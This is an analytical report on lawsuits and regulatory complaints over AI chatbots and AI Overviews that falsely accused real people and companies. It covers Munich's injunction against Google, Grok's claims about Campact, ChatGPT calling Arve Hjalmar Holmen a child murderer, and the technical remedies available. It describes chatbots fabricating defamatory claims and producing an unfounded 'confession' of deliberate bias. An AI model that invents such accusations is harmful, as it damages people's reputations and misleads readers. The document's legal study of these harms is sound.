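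odds after the confession = odds before × P(confession | bias is deliberate) ÷ P(confession | bias is not deliberate)

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there is a 1% chance that Google deliberately built in such a bias. Suppose also that the chatbot produces a confession in 60% of conversations like Starbuck's if Google did so, and in 50% if it did not. A confession would then raise the chance from 1% to only 1.2%. If confessions were equally likely either way, a confession would give the court no evidence about whether Google built in the bias.

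A chatbot can sometimes give accurate information about itself, because companies often put written instructions in front of each conversation and the chatbot can sometimes repeat them. If Google had written an instruction to disparage Starbuck, the AI might have been able to repeat it. But a bias that arose in training would leave no such text for the model to read. A chatbot also can't determine how many users received a particular claim unless it has access to the company's records.

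In the next stage of the case, Google's logs could show how many people asked about Starbuck and what they read. Experts could ask the model the same questions in neutral and leading forms, or ask it about people whom Google's executives have no reason to dislike. They could also ask a rival's chatbot whether its maker had deliberately biased it. If that chatbot produced a confession just as readily, a jury would have good reason to ignore both confessions. Documents and testimony from the engineers would be far better evidence than the chatbot's output about them.

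The figure of 2.8 million users is unverified and came from the chatbot that Starbuck accuses of inventing things. Adams nevertheless relied on it to infer that at least some people other than Starbuck had received the 22 statements, which helped his suit survive.

### What the suits have changed

The suits have moved much more slowly than the accusations.

| Suit | Most recent known outcome | Time from filing to that outcome |
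|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | OpenAI won without a trial | About 23 months |
| Wolf River v. Google | Returned to state court | 10 months |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Settled | 4 months |
| Starbuck v. Google | Allowed to proceed | 9 months |

Riehl needed 90 minutes to find out that the accusation against Walters was false. In Karbi Anglong, a crowd killed two men within two hours of the accusation against them. A court could not have intervened in time. In Starbuck's case, nine months passed before the judge decided that the suit could continue.

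The suits have not led to quick corrections either. Wolf River says that the false answer was still appearing in March 2025, six months after its staff found it. Starbuck's complaint describes false statements made almost two years after he first alerted Google. OpenAI blocked Hood's and Turley's names without a court order. Companies may have made other changes because of these suits without saying so, since admitting that a safeguard was missing could help the next plaintiff.

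Any larger effect has to come through deterrence. OpenAI won Walters's suit but still had to pay for its defense, which Goldman notes took at least six lawyers from three firms. A company facing hundreds of such cases would have a reason to prevent false accusations even if it expected to win nearly all of them.

The strength of that reason depends on the chance of losing. Suppose a chatbot makes 36,500 false accusations a year, one in 10,000 leads to a successful claim, and each successful claim costs the company $5 million. The expected cost is about $18 million a year. A safeguard that costs $5 million and prevents half of the accusations would save about $9 million, so it would pay for itself. If courts decide that a warning defeats most claims, and only one accusation in 100,000 leads to a successful claim, the same safeguard would save less than $1 million, and a company concerned only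 with its legal costs would not install it.

These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters so much how warnings are treated and whether victims come forward. Walters learned of the accusation against him only because the one person who read it knew him, and Wolf River learned of the one against it because its customers explained why they were leaving. Someone whose neighbours begin to avoid them without saying why may not know there is anything to sue over.

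## Court rulings and data protection complaints in Europe

German courts can order a company to stop making a false statement even if the company wasn't careless and the victim lost no money. Walters lost his case in Georgia partly because he could show neither carelessness nor loss. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop falsely linking two publishers to scams in its AI Overviews.

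### Two publishers and a search for "scam"

The judgment, LG München I (2026), case number 26 O 869/26, is dated 28 May. dpa's *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case* (2026) dates the ruling to Friday 12 June, but The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) had reported Google's response to it on 11 June.

One of the publishers has 12 imprints and runs an online bookshop, Verlagshaus24. It owns the other, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history as GeraMond. When someone typed "Verlagshaus24" into Google, it suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, the German word for a scam. On 20 and 26 January 2026, the AI Overviews for that search began with "yes". They described dubious business practices, including luring customers into subscriptions they had not knowingly agreed to, and advised readers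 on what to do.

Google's system had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. Both answers cited a law firm's warning that mentioned neither publisher. As in Wolf River's case, software could have caught part of the error by searching the cited page for the company's name.

The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address, and directed them to an online form. The lawyers filled it in, but a search on 10 February still produced much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later versions of the AI Overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

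### Why the court held Google responsible

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information. In 2018 Germany's highest civil court had ruled that a search engine needs to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation, because it can't investigate who wrote each page it lists.

The Munich judges found that this reasoning did not apply to AI Overviews. Google's system had rewritten the material in its own words under its own headings, and some of its claims appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could compare an answer with its sources without contacting anybody. The 2018 ruling had protected search engines partly because people can hardly use the internet without them, but people can manage without AI Overviews.

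The judges also pointed out that nobody else could be held responsible for an invented claim. The owners of the cited pages had never accused the publishers, so the publishers could not sue them. German prosecutors had faced the same problem in Bernklau's case, where the claims had no human author. The judges' argument is weaker when an AI Overview accurately repeats a defamatory page, because the victim can sue the page's author.

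Google also argued that sensible users know not to trust AI text blindly and can check the links. The court replied that readers' ability to disprove a statement does not excuse whoever made it. German courts treat newspaper headlines the same way, because many people read only the front page. The judges added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

Warnings had helped OpenAI against Walters in Georgia, where the judge considered what Riehl knew and believed, but the Munich judges considered what an average reader would understand.

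Google could not rely on freedom of opinion either. The court classed the claim that the publishers were known for dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a statement of fact. But the judges gave more weight to the publishers' reputation, because the opinion came from an algorithm and so expressed nobody's conviction, and because it rested on a false connection with other companies.

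### What the injunction can and cannot do

A preliminary injunction is a court order that applies before any full trial. It is meant to prevent further harm rather than compensate for past losses, as damages do, so the publishers didn't have to identify any lost customers. They supported their case with a sworn statement that they had no connection to the other companies. Google had to show that the most damaging factual claims were true, whereas an American plaintiff usually has to show that such claims are false.

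The order bars Google from repeating eight claims about the first publisher and seven about GeraMond. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000, or up to six months' detention for Google's managers. The judges refused to ban two other claims. One was that the publishers worked with a debt collection company. The judges did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not shown it was false. The other did not appear in either answer, though readers might have inferred it.

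Google objected that the offending text had already disappeared. The judges still saw a risk of repetition, because Google had not signed a binding promise backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would generate the claims again.

A model can repeat a false claim in different words. The order describes the banned claims in general terms, so a paraphrase would probably breach it. But the order also refers to the two answers that the publishers had saved, so this could be disputed. A new accusation, such as tax fraud, would require a new case.

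Someone also has to notice the breach. LG Berlin II (2026), a judgment on another dispute over AI answers, records that Google generates each answer afresh, so the same search may not produce the same text twice. If a banned claim reappeared in one answer out of 100, the publishers would have to repeat the search about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing it, though a customer might see it on the first attempt.

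### Google's response and the risk of overblocking

*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported on 15 June that Google planned to appeal. No appeal ruling seems to be public. A Google spokesperson told Xpert.Digital (2026) that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors", not how AI Overviews work in general. Google also told The Decoder that AI Overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web.

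That defence fails for the claims that appeared on none of the cited pages, but it is stronger for others. Google showed the court customer reviews that complained of poor service and of paid subscriptions that never arrived. The judges held that reviews by unknown people did not prove the complaints were true, and barred Google from presenting such claims as fact. If some of the complaints were justified, readers lost a useful warning. An AI Overview that attributed the complaints to named review sites would probably carry less legal risk.

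*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Grünecker, warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own could encourage overly restrictive moderation. Google could, for example, stop showing AI Overviews whenever someone searched for a company's name together with "scam". That would protect real fraudsters as well as honest publishers. Users would still see the ordinary links, so they would lose less than if Google removed the pages from its results. If a standalone chatbot refused to answer, they would have no such links to use instead.

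Grünecker prefers the approach in the Berlin judgment of 1 June 2026 (case 52 O 62/26 eV). A perfume company had objected to AI answers that named cheaper imitations of its products. The judges rejected its trademark claim, reasoning that users recognise such answers as summaries of other websites and know that Google doesn't sell perfume.

The two rulings are compatible, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026). The answers in the Berlin case stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to a source, while those in the Munich case added accusations that weren't in the search results. The legal questions also differed, because a company can describe somebody else's product without using the trademark to sell anything, but it can't excuse a false accusation by saying it was only a description.

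### Grok, a clinic's chatbot and a senior doctor

A Hamburg court had already ruled against xAI, the company behind Grok. On 6 August 2025, Grok's account on X listed Campact, a German campaign group, among organisations dependent on public money and stated that a high proportion of its funds came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and xAI offered no evidence to the contrary.

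In its order of 23 September (case 324 O 461/25), LG Hamburg (2025) held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements by presenting them on the account. The judges saw no reason to think that X users would discount a statement because AI had written it. Grok described its answers as based on facts, so users were likely to give them extra weight. The maximum fine was again €250,000 for each breach.

The court acted without an oral hearing, because the post was still online almost seven weeks after it appeared. An injunction is easier to enforce against a public post like this one than against answers Google generates afresh, because the post stays at a fixed address and looks the same to everyone. The claim about Campact alleged no crime, but the same reasoning could apply if Grok named an innocent person as a killer.

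The higher regional court in Hamm extended responsibility to a business with a chatbot on its website, a cosmetic surgery clinic. The chatbot told users that the clinic's two managing directors were medical specialists, although they did not hold those titles. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that on 12 May 2026 the court ordered the clinic to stop, in a judgment that was not yet final. The clinic's website itself had never described the directors as specialists, according to the text of the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organisation.

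The Hamm case concerned undeserved praise rather than defamation. Under its reasoning, though, someone falsely accused by a shop's or employer's chatbot could pursue the business that used the chatbot as well as the developer of the model. The Aachen ruling on Google's AI Mode, which protected a senior doctor, was closer to the Munich ruling.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, had never been accused of a crime when he asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that two boys aged seven and ten had been found dead in a pond near their home in December 2020, and that Holmen, their father, had been convicted of murdering them and trying to murder his third son. It added that he was serving Norway's maximum sentence of 21 years.

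Noyb (2025), a privacy campaign group in Vienna, points out in its complaint on Holmen's behalf that ChatGPT got some details right. He comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap between the supposed victims was close to the real one. It is unclear how ChatGPT produced these details. Its training text may have included his name beside the city's, and the rest may have been right by chance.

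True details can make a false story more convincing to people who know a little about the person. A close friend of Holmen would know that the boys were alive, but a new colleague might know only that he came from Trondheim and had three sons. In a statement quoted by Euronews (2025), Holmen said he was most scared that someone could read the answer and believe it. No one else is known to have read it before he complained.

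### The accuracy rule

noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law on personal data. Article 5(1)(d) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The complaint alleges a breach of this duty and does not depend on a second person having read the answer. An American defamation claim would have needed one.

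The group asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output and adjust its model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for temporary limits on the use of his data and suggested a fine. According to Euronews, OpenAI replied that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that web search had since improved its accuracy.

Much depends on what counts as a reasonable step. OpenAI could argue that adding search was one, since ChatGPT no longer repeats the story. OpenAI also warns users that answers may be wrong, but ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can't be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* quotes a task force of European regulators as saying that such measures are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". The task force's views were preliminary, and it did not decide Holmen's case.

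### Why one fact is hard to correct

In an earlier dispute over a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. A language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to determine how likely each next word is. The same weights help produce answers about many different people, and there is no separate file on each person that an engineer could edit.

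A much simplified example shows the difficulty. Suppose the chance that a model describes someone as a murderer is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(g + h))

g reflects the general pattern of the question, and h reflects the exact name. The model has learned almost nothing from an obscure name, so h is 0. If g is 1, the chance is 73%.

Engineers could cut the chance of a false accusation to 0.7% by lowering h to −6 for "Arve Hjalmar Holmen". But a question about "Arve Holmen" might not trigger the change, which would leave the chance at 73%. Lowering g by 6 would cover every spelling, but it would also affect answers about real murderers. For a convicted murderer with an h of 4, the chance of a correct answer would fall from 99% to 27%. The side effects are harder to predict in real models, which don't separate names from general patterns so neatly.

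Deleting training data may not help either, because the story of the murders may never have been in it. OpenAI also says it cannot find everything its training data contains about one person. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a complaint from the Netherlands. OpenAI told the complainant that it had no index of people and could search only for specific identifiers, such as an email address. It promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training, which would leave existing models unchanged.

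Filtering the few true facts about a person out of the training data could even make fabrication more likely, if Kalai and colleagues are right that models tend to guess about people who seldom appear in it.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Blocks or replaces answers containing a listed name or claim | May block true answers or miss new wording |
| Web search | Gives the model current pages to summarise | Fails if no page covers the person or the model misreads it |
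| Fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples) | Adjusts the weights of an existing model | May miss related questions or damage other answers |
| Retraining on filtered text | Produces a new model | Slow and expensive, and the new model may still guess |

Web search seems to have stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false story about Holmen. heise online reports that noyb suspects the data behind the error is still in the models. If so, the accusation could return when a model answers without searching. ChatGPT can now find accurate information about Holmen in news coverage of the complaint, but most private people have no such coverage.

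The most practical way to comply with an order like the one in Munich is probably to have a second model compare each draft answer with the list of banned claims. Unlike a filter for fixed phrases, the second model could recognise a paraphrase, but it would still make mistakes. If one draft in 100 contained a banned claim and the second model missed one in 20 of those, one answer in 2,000 would repeat a banned claim.

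### What the regulators have done

noyb had tried to keep Holmen's case in Norway by complaining only about OpenAI's American company. It argued that the Irish office mainly handled sales and had no real say over the model. The attempt failed, and by 30 June 2025 the Irish regulator had taken the lead. The case log kept by noyb has no later entry and still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026.

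The group's earlier complaint, about the date of birth, was handled similarly. Austria's regulator decided in September 2024 that the case was not its responsibility alone, and the Irish regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

In the Dutch case, some of the delay came before the Irish regulator contacted OpenAI. The complainant went to the Dutch regulator in October 2023. Ireland's Data Protection Commission received the file in April 2024 and wrote to OpenAI that September. OpenAI answered the complainant three weeks later. The Irish regulator eventually treated the complaint as withdrawn because the complainant had not replied to its last message, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI's explanation was adequate.

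Italy fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several breaches of the GDPR. A court in Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

### Who can use these routes, and how fast

The GDPR protects only natural persons, so the Munich publishers could not rely on it. German reputation law also covers companies and associations, but the claimant has to be recognisable in the statement. Neither law would have helped the Muslims and migrants whom rioters attacked after Southport, because the rumour didn't identify any of them.

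| Case | Starting point | Latest known result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campact and Grok | Post on 6 August 2025 | Injunction on 23 September 2025 | 48 days |
| Munich publishers and Google | Lawyers' letter on 2 February 2026 | Injunction on 28 May 2026 | 115 days |
| Dutch complaint about OpenAI | Complaint on 4 October 2023 | Closed on 9 May 2025 | 19 months |
| Holmen and OpenAI | Complaint on 20 March 2025 | Pending in late November 2026 | 20 months so far |

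None of these procedures is known to have stopped a false accusation before someone acted on it. The answers about the Munich publishers changed before the judgment, possibly because the publishers complained, but nobody has reported how many customers had already seen the original answers. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story about Holmen, though no regulator had ordered a change.

Injunctions are better suited to accusations that persist or return. With an order like the one in Munich, Bernklau could have asked a court to fine Microsoft when Copilot's false answers about him returned.
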